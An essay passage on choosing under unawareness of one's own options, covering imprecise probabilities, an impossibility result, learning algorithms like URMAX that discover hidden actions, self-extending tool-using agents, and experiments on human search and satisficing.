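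Wandering is worth more if she can refuse what she finds and still take the flat. The ordinary value of 30 assumes that she loses the flat, worth 55, by going out for the day. Suppose instead that the landlord will hold it until tomorrow, and that signing a day later is worth 2 less to her. If she finds nothing she can still sign, so the ordinary value of wandering is 53. With the same *ξ* and *v*\*, wandering now comes to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 53 = 62.4, and it beats signing at once as long as *v*\* is above 63. She also knows that *v*\* is at least 53, because she could refuse a home she didn't like and sign for the flat tomorrow. She doesn't need an exact value for *v*\*, only some reason to think that a surprise would, on average, be moderately better than what she has.

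### Using a set of probabilities instead

An agent who can't justify a single number could instead represent her beliefs by a set of probability distributions, containing every distribution she can't rule out. Karni and Vierø report that the economist Asen Kochov used such a set to model someone who knows that her picture of the world may be incomplete.

She then needs a rule for choosing. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed one in 1989, in which she works out each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and takes the option whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose the landlord is still holding the flat, and the tenant thinks that *ξ* could be anything from 0 to 0.4 and *v*\* anything from 53 to 150. The value of wandering then lies between 53 and 91.8. Its lowest figure is below the lease's value of 55, so she signs at once, passing up a possible gain of almost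 37 to avoid a possible loss of 2. As long as her set includes a *ξ* of 0, she will never give up anything under this rule to look for options she can't describe.

In Truman Bewley's alternative approach, the agent doesn't have to rank every pair of options, and she stays with the status quo when she can't compare them. According to Svetlova and van Elst, he proposed this partly because the agent may not know at the outset which acts are available. The list of acts is rarely questioned in that literature. But dropping the complete ranking doesn't add any options to the list, and a tenant who stays where she is whenever she is in doubt is unlikely to discover new ones.

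A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of rule. According to *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, no rule for choosing with sets of distributions can satisfy three plausible principles. The agent in the post may choose at random, with any probabilities it likes. The principles are:

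- *Consequentialism*: the agent's choice depends only on its set of distributions over outcomes for each action.
- *Symmetry between actions*: if two actions swap consequences, the agent swaps the probabilities with which it chooses them.
- *Reflective stability*: if the agent can choose between acting as it normally would and acting in some other way, it chooses to act as it normally would. (The principle makes an exception for ties.)

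One of two buttons, A and B, wins a prize. The winner is A under wiring 1 and B under wiring 2. The agent has no probability for either wiring, so its set of distributions contains one for each. Swapping the cables turns each wiring into the other and leaves the set unchanged. By consequentialism, the agent must press A as often as before, and by symmetry it must press A as often as it used to press B. It therefore presses each button half the time.

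Now the agent can have a replacement press the buttons instead, and the replacement chooses A 75% of the time. The replacement would have a 75% chance of winning under wiring 1 and a 25% chance under wiring 2, while the agent would have a 50% chance under both. Reflective stability requires the agent to press the buttons itself.

In the last case, somebody tosses a coin after the agent has decided who will play. On heads, the player presses a button as before. On tails, the buttons do nothing, and the player wins under wiring 1 and loses under wiring 2. This time the replacement always presses B.

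| | Who plays | Chance of winning under wiring 1 | Chance of winning under wiring 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | Replacement | 75% | 25% |
| No coin | The agent itself | 50% | 50% |
| Coin | The agent itself | 75% | 25% |
| Coin | Replacement | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability again requires the agent to choose itself, which now means choosing 75/25 over 50/50. But without the coin it had to choose 50/50 over 75/25. Under consequentialism, only the figures matter, and they are the same in both cases, so the principles contradict each other.

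The argument doesn't work against an agent with a single probability distribution. If the agent thinks the wirings are equally likely, 75/25 and 50/50 both average 50%, and the exception for ties applies. If it thinks one wiring is more likely, swapping the cables changes its beliefs, so it doesn't have to press each button half the time.

An agent that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule runs into this conflict. It chooses 50/50 both times, because 50% is better than a worst case of 25%. With the coin, it would therefore rather hand over to a replacement than act as it actually will. This preference makes sense, because tails already favours wiring 1 and pressing B on heads evens things out. But once the coin has landed heads, the agent no longer has any reason to even things out, and goes back to pressing each button half the time. It could avoid this by sticking to a plan it made before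 the toss, but then its choice would depend on more than its current set of distributions, which consequentialism rules out.

The post lists several possible responses without settling on one. We might loosen the definition of reflective stability to treat some different ways of behaving as equivalent. We might look in the structure of minds for whatever should replace utility functions, instead of deriving it from principles of consistency. It may make no sense to lack a probability for a yes-or-no question, in which case the agent with two wirings couldn't exist. Or perhaps every way of behaving in that situation is wrong. If the alternative to these responses is giving up one of the three principles, reflective stability looks like the weakest, since people who are cautious about unknown odds often have good reason to want their later choices bound in advance.

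The result concerns unknown outcomes. Although the post discusses unawareness, its agent has a finite list of actions and a finite list of things that might happen, and lacks only a probability for how they are connected. The tenant could use a set of distributions to represent her doubts about the late licence or about *ξ*. But those distributions don't cover renting the houseboat, and adding more distributions over the same actions wouldn't include it.

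## Can an agent learn to act well when it does not know all its actions?

The agent in *Unintended Consequences* can put a value on surprises, but its set of actions never changes. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier worked on a model in which the set grows. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010), published in the same year as pjeby's comment, asks when an agent that at first knows only some of its actions can learn to do almost as well as if it had known them all.

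### An extra action called "explore"

The model builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes repeated choice. At each step, the agent is in some situation and picks an action. The action yields a reward, and the probability of each possible next situation depends only on the current situation and the action. For example, a robot that steps down a staircase might land safely with probability 0.9 and fall with probability 0.1. (Textbooks call the situations "states", but they aren't states in Savage's sense, because the agent's actions affect which one it is in.) A *policy* is a rule for what to do at each point, and the agent wants the policy with the highest average reward per step.

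An agent that doesn't know the rewards or the probabilities can learn them by trying actions. In RMAX, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, the agent assumes that any action it hasn't tested enough will yield the highest possible reward, which gives it a reason to test that action. After enough tests, it replaces this optimistic assumption with the results it has observed.

RMAX can also handle situations it has never encountered, because it can try its usual actions there. Halpern and colleagues therefore thought that unknown situations cause no major problems. Unknown actions are harder to handle, because an agent can't try an action it doesn't know about.

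In this model, the agent initially knows only some of its actions, plus an extra one called *explore*. Exploring leaves the agent in the same situation but may reveal a hidden action, which the agent can then test like any other. The model applies only to agents that know they may be unaware of some actions, since others would have no reason to explore.

How hard it is to find something depends on the *discovery probability*, *D*(*j*, *t*). This is the chance that the agent's *t*-th exploration in a situation succeeds, given that the previous *t* − 1 failed and that *j* actions remain hidden there. Halpern and colleagues assume that having more hidden actions never makes it harder to find one. The effect of repeated failure depends on the kind of search:

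- Someone looking for the on/off button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each try, because she has fewer places left to check.
- Someone looking for a proof becomes less likely to find one. Halpern and colleagues explain this by her growing suspicion that no proof exists. But *D* already assumes that there is something to find, so a better explanation may be that she tries her most promising ideas first.
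- An agent that tests possibilities at random has the same chance every time.

To say what counts as learning to act well, we choose a small margin *ε* and a small chance of failure *δ*. The agent acts *near-optimally* if, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, its average reward eventually comes within *ε* of what the best policy would earn, and stays there. The best policy may use any action, including those the agent hasn't found. (Some policies take a very long time to reach their average, so the agent only has to match those that get there within a set time.)

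### The threshold

Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally depends on *D*(1, *t*), the chance of finding an action when only one is hidden. The chance that the first *t* explorations all fail is

(1 − *D*(1, 1)) × (1 − *D*(1, 2)) × … × (1 − *D*(1, *t*)).

If every *D*(1, *t*) is less than 1, this product shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of all the *D*(1, *t*) is infinite. Halpern and colleagues proved two results:

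- If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally.
- If the sum is finite and every *D*(1, *t*) is less than 1, no algorithm can guarantee this. There is some fixed amount by which any algorithm may fall short of the best average reward.

The negative result requires at least one hidden action, at least two situations, and a highest possible reward greater than the agent can earn with the actions it knows. With two or more situations, the action the agent needs may be the only one hidden in its situation, so the result requires the sum of *D*(1, *t*) to be finite. With just one situation, all *j* hidden actions are in that situation, so the sum of *D*(*j*, *t*) must be finite instead.

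The negative result holds even if the agent knows every situation, the number of actions, the highest possible reward, and everything about the actions it already has.

Suppose there is one situation and one hidden action. The table compares three discovery probabilities.

| *D*(1, *t*) | Chance of success on tries 1, 2 and 10 | Sum over all *t* | Explorations that suffice | Chance of having found nothing by then |
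|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 25%, 11%, 0.8% | about 0.64 | no number | always above 50% |
| 0.05 | 5%, 5%, 5% | infinite | 88 | 1.1% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 50%, 33%, 9% | infinite | 121 | 0.8% |

In the first row, the chance of *t* failures in a row is (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). This is 3/4 after one exploration, 2/3 after two and about 0.505 after a hundred, and it never falls to one half. If the known action pays 55 per step and the hidden one pays 90, as the tenant's lease and the houseboat do, no policy can have an expected reward above 72.5. The agent may know that the hidden action exists and pays 90. Halpern and colleagues compare this to looking for a proof that P ≠ NP, an open problem in computer science. A mathematician may know that such a proof would be very valuable without knowing what it is.

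For the other two rows, the number of explorations comes from a bound in the paper. The agent should explore until the sum of the *D*(1, *t*) reaches ln(4*N*/*δ*), where *N* is the number of situations. With one situation and *δ* = 0.05, this is ln 80, or about 4.38. The sum reaches that value after 88 explorations if *D*(1, *t*) is always 0.05, and after 121 if it is 1/(*t* + 1). The bound is conservative. It keeps the chance of missing the action to at most 1 in 80, which leaves room for other errors, such as misjudging how good an action is. When *D*(1, *t*) is 1/(*t* + 1), the chance of *t* failures is exactly 1/(*t* + 1), so 79 explorations would be enough to meet that target.

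### When does the agent stop exploring?

URMAX, a modification of RMAX, achieves the positive result. It treats exploring as one more action to test. Halpern and colleagues define *K*₀ as the number of explorations needed to reach the bound. After exploring *K*₀ times in a situation, URMAX sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so it stops exploring there for the rest of that run. If the situation had hidden actions, *K*₀ explorations will very probably have revealed one. This guarantee covers only one discovery, so finding several hidden actions requires restarting the count after each one.

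URMAX calculates *K*₀ from upper limits on the number of situations, the number of actions, the highest reward and the time that a good policy takes to reach its average reward. It doesn't need to be given these limits, because it starts with low guesses and restarts with higher ones if it finds, say, more actions than it had guessed. If nothing contradicts its guesses, it follows its current policy for a while and then raises the guesses anyway.

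URMAX therefore stops exploring within each run but always starts again in a later one. At some point its policy becomes near-optimal, but the algorithm doesn't detect when this happens. The agent also never learns for certain that it has found all its actions.

The assumption that having more hidden actions does not make it harder to find one is important here. Halpern and colleagues give an example without it, in which *D*(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*) and the *i*-th action has a reward of *i*. If the agent knows that there are at most ten actions, then after 190 failures in a row it can be 95% sure of having found any that exist. If it knows of no such limit, it can never be sure. Suppose the best action it has found has a reward of 5 and it has just failed 1,000 times in a row. There might still be 9,000 hidden actions, the best with a reward of 9,000. A run of 1,000 failures would then have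 a probability of 90%.

Halpern and colleagues think it would be strange for hidden actions to be harder to find when there are more of them, but it isn't so strange if the space to search grows too. For example, an unfamiliar city may offer more kinds of home than a village, but a newcomer may take longer to find the first one.

The time URMAX needs depends on how quickly the sum of the *D*(1, *t*) grows. Learning takes *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the quantities that make the problem hard, such as the number of situations and 1/*δ*. This is possible if the sum after *T* explorations grows at least as fast as a multiple of ln *T*. Both successful cases in the table meet this condition, but the number of explorations they need can differ a good deal. Making *δ* a hundred times smaller raises that number from 88 to 180 for the constant chance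 of 0.05, and from 121 to about 12,200 for 1/(*t* + 1).

If the sum grows only like ln(ln *T* + 1), learning takes exponential time. The sum still grows without bound, but it doesn't reach ln 80 until about 2 × 10³⁴ explorations. Halpern and colleagues proved that no other algorithm could do much better than URMAX, so the delay isn't a defect of the method.

### Does this answer the objection?

In one sense, URMAX answers pjeby's objection that choosing by utility assumes you know all your options. It maximises reward without starting from a complete list of actions, and the standard it eventually meets takes account of the actions it didn't know at first. The result concerns unknown actions, not just unknown events or outcomes.

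However, the designer has to give the agent *D*. Halpern and colleagues describe *D* as the agent's own subjective probability, but the guarantee holds only if *D* matches the real chance of success. Suppose the agent believes that *D* is always 0.05 when it is really 1/(*t* + 1)². After 88 failures, the agent calculates that if there were a hidden action, it would have had only a 1.1% chance of missing it, so it stops, although the real chance was about 51%.

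Experience can't fully correct this kind of mistake, because whether the sum is infinite depends on the chances of success indefinitely far into the future. Two versions of *D* could agree on the first million explorations, with one leading to an infinite sum and the other to a finite one. So an agent that has to work out *D* for itself can't tell from its record whether the sum is infinite.

The designer also has to supply the explore action. In chess it might stand for thinking, and in a video game for pressing keys to see what happens. For the tenant, it might be wandering by the canal or talking to friends. The model includes the chance that exploring will succeed but not how it produces a new action, and pjeby wanted a decision-maker that could produce new actions itself. Halpern and colleagues mention that it may make sense to have several explore actions. The tenant would then need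 one *D* for wandering and another for talking to friends.

The theorem also concerns an average over unlimited time, which no finite amount of exploring can lower. This is why URMAX can do without a figure like *v*\* for the value of a surprise, and can explore as if it expected the highest possible reward. The tenant can't do this, because her old lease runs out on Friday. If she has time for only ten explorations, the threshold could mislead her. With *D* = 1/(*t* + 1)², she has a 45% chance of finding the hidden option in ten tries, compared with 40% when *D* is always 0.05, yet the theorem rules out learning to act near-optimally only in the first case. With so little time, she would do better to compare what she would lose by exploring once more with what she would expect to gain, as she would when using the reservation value for flats. Halpern and colleagues leave open what an agent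 should do when it can't learn to act near-optimally.

### Teaching a robot to walk

The same researchers later applied the model to a simulated DARwIn-OP, a humanoid robot about 45 cm tall with 20 joint motors (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*). The robot had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away, and any way of moving counted as walking.

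Each action was a sequence of four sets of joint positions and lasted about half a second. Six of the leg and ankle joints mattered most. If each of these joints can take two positions, there are (2⁶)⁴ = 16,777,216 possible actions, and if each can take three, there are about 282 billion. Most of these make the robot fall over. Rong and colleagues called an action useful if it moved the robot without a fall, and treated the robot as unaware of the useful actions it hadn't yet found. The robot explored by testing possible actions at random.

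In a third run, a human expert gave the robot hints before it started. These included the directions in which some joints move when people walk, an action for standing up, and the advice that the mirror image of a useful action is probably useful too. The expert also suggested allowing more positions for the ankles. Each run lasted 24 hours.

| | Two positions, random search | Three positions, random search | Expert hints |
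|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 16.8 million | 282 billion | 6.6 trillion |
| Useful actions found | 131 | 89 | 180 |
| Best average progress per action | 4.3 cm | 6.8 cm | 8.4 cm |

Altogether, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The best one was to walk backwards. Rong and colleagues give its speed as 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the highest speed known for this robot. (The table in their paper gives the same figure per action, and an action lasts only half a second, so one of the units may be wrong.)

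They also tried two simpler methods for 24 hours each. Random sequences of actions never took the robot further than 34 cm before it fell. Searching for useful actions and repeating each one produced a single successful way of walking, at 0.0058 metres per second.

URMAX clearly did better than these methods, but the comparison between its own three runs is weaker evidence, because there was only one run of each kind and the third differed from the others in both the hints and the ankle positions. Rong and colleagues write that allowing more positions led to more useful actions and faster walking, but in their own figures the number of useful actions fell from 131 to 89. Bad hints from the expert made the robot do worse than random search.

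The runs were also far too short for the theorem's guarantee to apply. If exactly one useful action is hidden among 16.8 million, each random test finds it with probability 1/16,777,216. Even with a single situation, the sum of these probabilities would take about 73.5 million tests to reach ln 80, or more than a year at half a second per test. Rong and colleagues show that if a teacher keeps the chance of discovery above some fixed level, the learning time depends on the number of useful actions rather than the number of possible ones.

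The researchers defined the whole space of joint positions in advance, and it resembles the table of muscle movements that a defender of utility offered pjeby. No action was missing from the space, so the robot only had to find out which ones worked. This matters for the objection because the robot's hidden actions are closer to options it hadn't examined than to options it hadn't conceived of.

### Learning from someone who knows more

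A more direct way to discover a new action is to be told about it. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, Innes and Lascarides (2019) replaced random exploration with an expert who knows every action and never makes a mistake. The expert watches the agent and mostly stays silent. But if the agent's results fall too far below the best possible, and enough time has passed since the last advice, the expert names an action that would have been better than the one the agent just took. If that action is new to the agent, the agent adds it to its list.

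The expert's advice can also reveal missing facts. Suppose the expert recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the agent. The agent can infer that the situations differ in some way it isn't aware of, and it asks the expert what the difference is.

In one test, a robot had to fetch coffee for its owner, and would get wet if it rained and it had no umbrella. At first it was aware of only one of its four actions, moving, and one fact, whether its owner had coffee. With the expert's help, it learned the best policy. In a larger test, set in a factory, the agent started out aware of four of its 14 actions and learned to act near-optimally.

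The expert behaves like pjeby's agent, because it intervenes only when the learner's results go outside a tolerance. When Innes and Lascarides made the coffee expert more tolerant, the robot typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella. It was already doing well enough, and an umbrella would have raised its reward only slightly. The tenant also risks never learning about a better option if she lowers her aspiration level and accepts a flat.

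Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's shortfall eventually settles within the expert's tolerance. This is a strong guarantee that doesn't require the agent to know *D*, but it does require an expert whose own list is complete.

### New situations, same actions

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, present a model with a similar aim but a fixed set of actions. Their agent can arrive in a situation it didn't know existed, like a spacecraft leaving its home planet. They write that nobody in reinforcement learning had studied this scenario, but the RMAX algorithm could already handle new situations.

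When the agent reaches a new situation, it estimates the situation's value as the average of its estimates for the situations it knows. The learning method works only if the agent's estimates are never too low, because the agent might otherwise give up on something good. The average is high enough if the new situation is worth no more than the average known one. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that this is very probably true of every unknown situation, and call this assumption the *homeland condition*.

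The condition may suit a spacecraft leaving a habitable planet, but it assumes away the most interesting possibility, that an unknown option is better than the known ones. The tenant's two flats are worth 40 and 55, an average of 47.5. If she made the same assumption about homes she hadn't thought of, she would be almost certain that none was worth more than 47.5, even though the houseboat is worth 90.

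They also assume that any action, taken in any situation, has some chance of leading to any other situation. With ten steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and *δ* = 0.05, that chance must be at least 0.4%, which limits the model to 244 situations. The agent will then very probably reach them all within the first 100 episodes, whatever it does. Under these assumptions, the agent's average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. But an agent that will very probably reach every situation anyway hardly needs a reason to search, and the model gives it no way to discover a new action.

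### Agents that extend their own set of actions

Some recent AI agents do change what they can do. These agents use a language model to choose actions, many of which are calls to *tools*, meaning programs that look something up or carry out a task. In several papers from 2026, however, "evolving" the set of actions means selecting from tools that already exist:

- The agent in *AnyAct* (2026) builds a working set from a much larger and changing collection, and demotes tools that prove unreliable.
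- *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that keeps revising its set of tools for each kind of task, always choosing from a fixed registry.
- *RS-Claw* (2026), on agents that analyse satellite and aerial data, includes actions for finding out which tools are available. This is close to the explore action, but the agent searches a ready-made tree of skills.

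All of these agents deal with unexamined options. A tool that nobody has put in the collection can't turn up in the search.

Other systems write new tools. *AT-AT* (2026) describes an optimiser that studies records of an agent's work and improves its tools. In one example, a customer with three phone lines needed roaming switched on for one of them. The agent could look up the customer but not the line directly, and it sometimes picked the wrong one. The optimiser wrote a tool that finds the line from its phone number. With this tool, the agent chose the right line in all five trials, whereas an agent with only improved tool descriptions chose the wrong line in seven of 30. Five trials are very few, since the second agent would also choose correctly five times in a row about a quarter of the time. The new tool mostly saved a step, because the agent could already have found the right line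 by checking all three.

People may still have to supply the idea for the tool. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (2026) describes an agent whose initial actions include "action creation", but a user has to tell it what action to create. The agent can then test and refine the action itself.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, outlines a design that depends less on people. The agent first tries its existing skills. If none of them can complete the task, it asks its language model to draft a new one, tests the draft in an isolated environment and stores it if it works. The search begins when existing skills fail, as in pjeby's account, and the drafting step partly specifies what the explore action involves.

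The language model has learned from so much human writing that it may well suggest something the agent's designers never thought of. But to apply the threshold theorem, we would need to know how the agent's chance of drafting a useful skill changes after repeated failures. If it keeps producing variations on the same idea, its chance of success could fall so quickly that the sum of the chances over all drafts is finite, and it might never find the skill it needs however many drafts it writes.

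## How do people find options, and which model fits them?

pjeby's objection is partly a claim about people, who supposedly look for something acceptable instead of ranking a complete list. Experiments can test this, but most of them show participants every option. This makes it easy to see which options people miss, but it also means that no option is unconceived.

### Forty sums on a screen

In the experiment with written-out sums from Dean's lecture, reported in *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin gave New York University undergraduates lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums, each worth its total in dollars. Short sums had three additions and subtractions, and long ones had seven. The students had seen a graph of how the amounts varied. Most were small and the average was $4, but a few were much larger, up to $35.

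In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit and received the value of their final selection in two rounds drawn at random.

| Options on the list | Missed the best (short sums) | Missed the best (long sums) | Average loss (short sums) | Average loss (long sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 24% | $0.41 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 22% | 56% | $1.10 | $4.00 |
| 40 | 29% | 65% | $2.30 | $7.12 |

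The students may have missed these because they stopped before checking every sum, or because they checked them all and made arithmetic mistakes. We can't tell which from their final choices. As Caplin and colleagues point out, if we assume that people may have considered any part of a list, and we don't know which part, we can explain whatever they choose. The economist who inferred readers' preferences from book sales had the same problem.

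This is why the second version, with 76 students, paid each student for the sum they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, with early moments more likely than late ones. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the students said they had always kept their selection on the best sum they had found so far.

If someone looks at the sums one at a time and switches only to better ones, each selection should be worth at least as much as the one before. Almost 70% of the students followed this pattern in more than nine out of ten switches. Of the 76 students, 68 fit the pattern better than 95% of simulations that made the same number of switches but chose at random.

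The arithmetic explanation did much worse. Caplin and colleagues fitted a model in which students look at every sum but misjudge its value. For 40 long sums, it predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. Even for 40 short sums, the model needed a typical error of about $3.50, nearly as much as the average option was worth.

To estimate the thresholds, the researchers assumed that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same threshold, apart from random variation. They counted a student as having stopped only if she submitted her choice while a better sum was still on the list. The threshold rule matched 82% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and about 80% when they were long. Guessing would match 50%. The rule fitted six of the 68 students very badly, but leaving them out barely changed the estimates.

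Students who found a valuable sum with their first selection stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer, so students weren't simply stopping after a fixed time either.

About half of the students worked from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best sum when it was lower down. In another experiment, 21 students saw lists of sums with one to nine operations. Eleven of them tended to begin with the easier sums, although the researchers had told them that difficulty was unrelated to value. These results give some support to pjeby's remark that we take whatever acceptable option occurs to us first, since features unrelated to quality can determine what we examine first.

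### Simon's threshold or the optimal one?

A fixed threshold fits both Simon's account and optimal search. But the two theories make different predictions about how the threshold should change, and Caplin and colleagues used these predictions to compare them.

In the standard version, the optimal threshold stays the same throughout the search. In the version with the random moment, it should fall over time, because the computer becomes more and more likely to have recorded the student's selection already. The optimal threshold *z* at time *t* satisfies

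E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)] = *κ*/(*q* × *J*(*t*)),

where *X* is the value of the next sum, *κ* is the cost of searching for one more period, *q* is the chance that a period's search reveals a sum's value, and *J*(*t*) is the chance that searching can still affect the payment. As *J*(*t*) falls, each find has to bring a larger improvement to be worth the effort, so *z* falls.

The students did respond to the weaker incentive to keep looking. Averaged over the six kinds of list, they missed the best sum 33.7% of the time in the standard version and 43.6% in the version with the random moment. The time limit explains part of this difference, since another 29 students who had two minutes but no random moment missed it 39.5% of the time. The estimated thresholds were also lower with the random moment in four of the six kinds of list.

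But the threshold showed no sign of falling during the search. Suppose a student accepts one sum early in a round and rejects another at a later point in a different round. If her threshold falls over time, the sum she accepted must be worth more than the one she rejected. In 32% of such comparisons, it was worth less. A fixed threshold implies that every accepted sum is worth more than every rejected one, regardless of timing, and 24% of comparisons violated this.

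Optimal search also has trouble explaining why thresholds rose with the length of the list. In the standard version, the estimated thresholds for short sums were about $10 with ten options, $12 with 20 and $16 with 40. For someone who wanted to maximise her average earnings, a threshold is optimal if the cost of checking one more sum equals the average gain from checking it. With the amounts in this experiment, that gain is roughly 4*e*^(−*z*/4) dollars at a threshold of *z* dollars. The implied cost is therefore about 32 cents per sum on the shortest list, 21 cents on the middle one and 6 cents on the longest, even though the sums were equally hard on all three lists.

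Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have brought a habit into the laboratory. In everyday life we often don't know how options vary, so looking at more of a long list can teach us what is available. The tenant who had just arrived in a new city had this reason to view a fourth flat. The students already knew how the amounts varied, so looking further couldn't teach them this, but they may have done it out of habit. The habit would be a rule of thumb of the sort Simon described.

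The comparison is a little unfair to optimal search, which made definite predictions, some of which failed. Simon's theory doesn't specify the threshold, so almost any stable threshold would count in its favour. The data support the claim that people stop at a threshold much better than they support any explanation of where that threshold comes from.

Other experiments suggest that people do weigh costs and benefits, but only roughly. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a review of more than 60 years of research, describes an experiment by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues with eight products that had nine features each. Finding the best order in which to inspect the features takes far too much computation. Participants instead behaved as if they compared stopping now with stopping after one more feature. Russell and Wefald used the same shortcut in their programs. The review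 also reports that people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule.

### Aspiration levels at work

Outside a laboratory, nobody tells people how the options vary, so field studies better test Simon's claim that thresholds work without much information. In *Adaptive Heuristic Pricing*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016) followed advertisements for two BMW models on a German website for 15 months. They could trace the whole price history of 16,356 used cars from 628 dealers. A dealer's threshold, or aspiration level, is the asking price, and the dealer sells to the first buyer who will pay it.

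| What the dealer does | Dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Holds each price for a fixed time, about 24 days on average, then lowers it | 320 | 64% |
| Holds the first price for about 47 days, the second for 40 and the third for 37 | 171 | 31% |
| Never changes the price | 117 | 3% |
| Follows no common pattern | 20 | 2% |

In the journal version, *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) report that 97% of the dealers used an aspiration-level rule. That figure includes the 117 who never changed a price; they have a standard, but it doesn't adapt. Without them, the share is 78%.

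The dealers adjusted the rule slightly to local conditions. They held prices for about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region, perhaps because dealers in a busy market find out sooner that a car won't sell at its current price. The number of competitors, population density and local income together explained only about 3% of the variation in how long dealers waited.

Artinger and Gigerenzer also estimated that the dealers made an average profit of 18%, and would have made 7% if they had set prices at random in the way a standard model of the whole market prescribes. This is good evidence that a simple rule can beat a particular optimising model in practice. But it doesn't show that the dealers beat the best pricing policy, because the researchers didn't compare them with a dealer who works out when to lower the price of each car. Starting high and coming down could well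 be close to optimal for a seller who is still learning what buyers will pay.

Artinger and colleagues describe similar results for other decisions. They compared two utility models with four satisficing rules for when taxi drivers end their shifts. Satisficing rules, such as stopping after a fixed number of hours or a fixed income, gave the best predictions for the vast majority of drivers. The drivers could hardly predict their hourly earnings, so they had little to base a calculation on. In another study, researchers tracked shoppers' eyes as they chose among packets of instant noodles. A model with a separate standard for each feature, like Simon's, predicted their choices much better than an expected-utility model did. After finding an acceptable packet, the shoppers kept gathering information for a while to check it.

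Firms seem to use both of the adjustments Simon described. According to the research in the review, a firm with unsatisfactory results first looks for a solution close to what it already does. If that fails, it searches more widely, and it changes its aspiration level only after that. A tenant who behaved this way would look beyond flats before she settled for a bad one. A study of news magazines found that they mostly set their goals by their own past performance, and began to pay attention to their competitors' performance when they were close to bankruptcy.

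In all of these cases, the options come from a familiar source. The dealer waits for buyers, and the shopper stands in front of a shelf. Berg (2010), in *Success from Satisficing and Imitation*, studied how people choose where to locate a business, a decision that comes without a ready-made list of options. He interviewed 49 business owners and senior managers in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, all of whom had risked their own money on the choice. Most had considered very few locations, which they had often found by chance while doing something else.

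One developer noticed a large piece of empty land while driving to play golf and thought it could become something notable. The developer asked their spouse to drive past it, then calculated that it would probably return at least 20% a year within two or three years, and went ahead. Other investors had thresholds too. Petrol station owners wanted at least 10% a year within one or two years, and shopping centre landlords wanted 80% of the units let within a year.

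An economist could reply that these owners stopped early because searching is expensive. A few of them did say that looking at more properties wouldn't have been worth it. Berg answers that none of them had put a figure on the cost or the expected benefit. This shows only that they didn't do the calculation, and people can follow a good stopping rule without having calculated it. Berg also argues that an optimal searcher would have to consider every possible length of search, which would save no effort. That argument is too strong, because in the simplest search model the searcher only has to consider one more look.

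The golf story is a bigger problem for optimal search than the missing calculations are. With a stopping rule, the developer can decide whether to look at another site after seeing this one, but the rule can't explain how a drive to a golf course made this site an option. The evidence is limited because Berg chose people who were convenient to interview and well placed in business, and they were describing their own past decisions. Owners whose chance discoveries had ruined them would have been less likely to take part.

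### What comes to mind

To study how people come up with options, some psychologists have asked them to suggest their own instead of showing them a list. In *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987), Charles Gettys and colleagues gave participants practical problems with no fixed set of solutions, such as a university parking shortage. The researchers pooled everyone's suggestions and estimated how much a person would lose by leaving out the good ones. Individuals missed many promising options, including whole groups of related ones, and the estimated losses were substantial.

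This is much closer to the houseboat case than the lists of sums were. But the participants had probably heard of most of the acts they missed. Someone who doesn't suggest a shuttle bus still knows what one is, so she is more like the tenant who walks past houseboats every morning than the newcomer who has never seen one. The method also can't detect an act that nobody in the group thought of, so if anything it underestimates how much people miss.

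People may not notice such gaps, either. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. The experiment was about unknown events, not unknown options, but it suggests that a list can look complete just because someone has written it down. If the same is true of options, a tenant with a neat list of flats would have little reason to ask what else is available.

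The results are more encouraging when people know a situation well. Gary Klein and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (1995), asked 16 players at two skill levels to think aloud while choosing moves in four difficult positions. The first move a player considered was, on average, much better than a randomly chosen legal move. Simon's 1955 paper did not explain the order in which players examine moves, but in 1973 he and William Chase proposed that patterns stored in memory bring plausible moves to mind, and that players examine those first. If good moves tend to come first, a satisficer can do well by considering very few moves.

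Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found something similar in *Take the First* (2003). They showed 85 young handball players short scenes from matches and froze each one at a moment of decision. Each player immediately said what he would do with the ball, then had more time to study the picture, name further options and pick the best. Experts rated the options. The first tended to be better than the later ones, and players who named more options tended to make worse final choices. In about 40% of cases, a player's final choice differed from his first idea.

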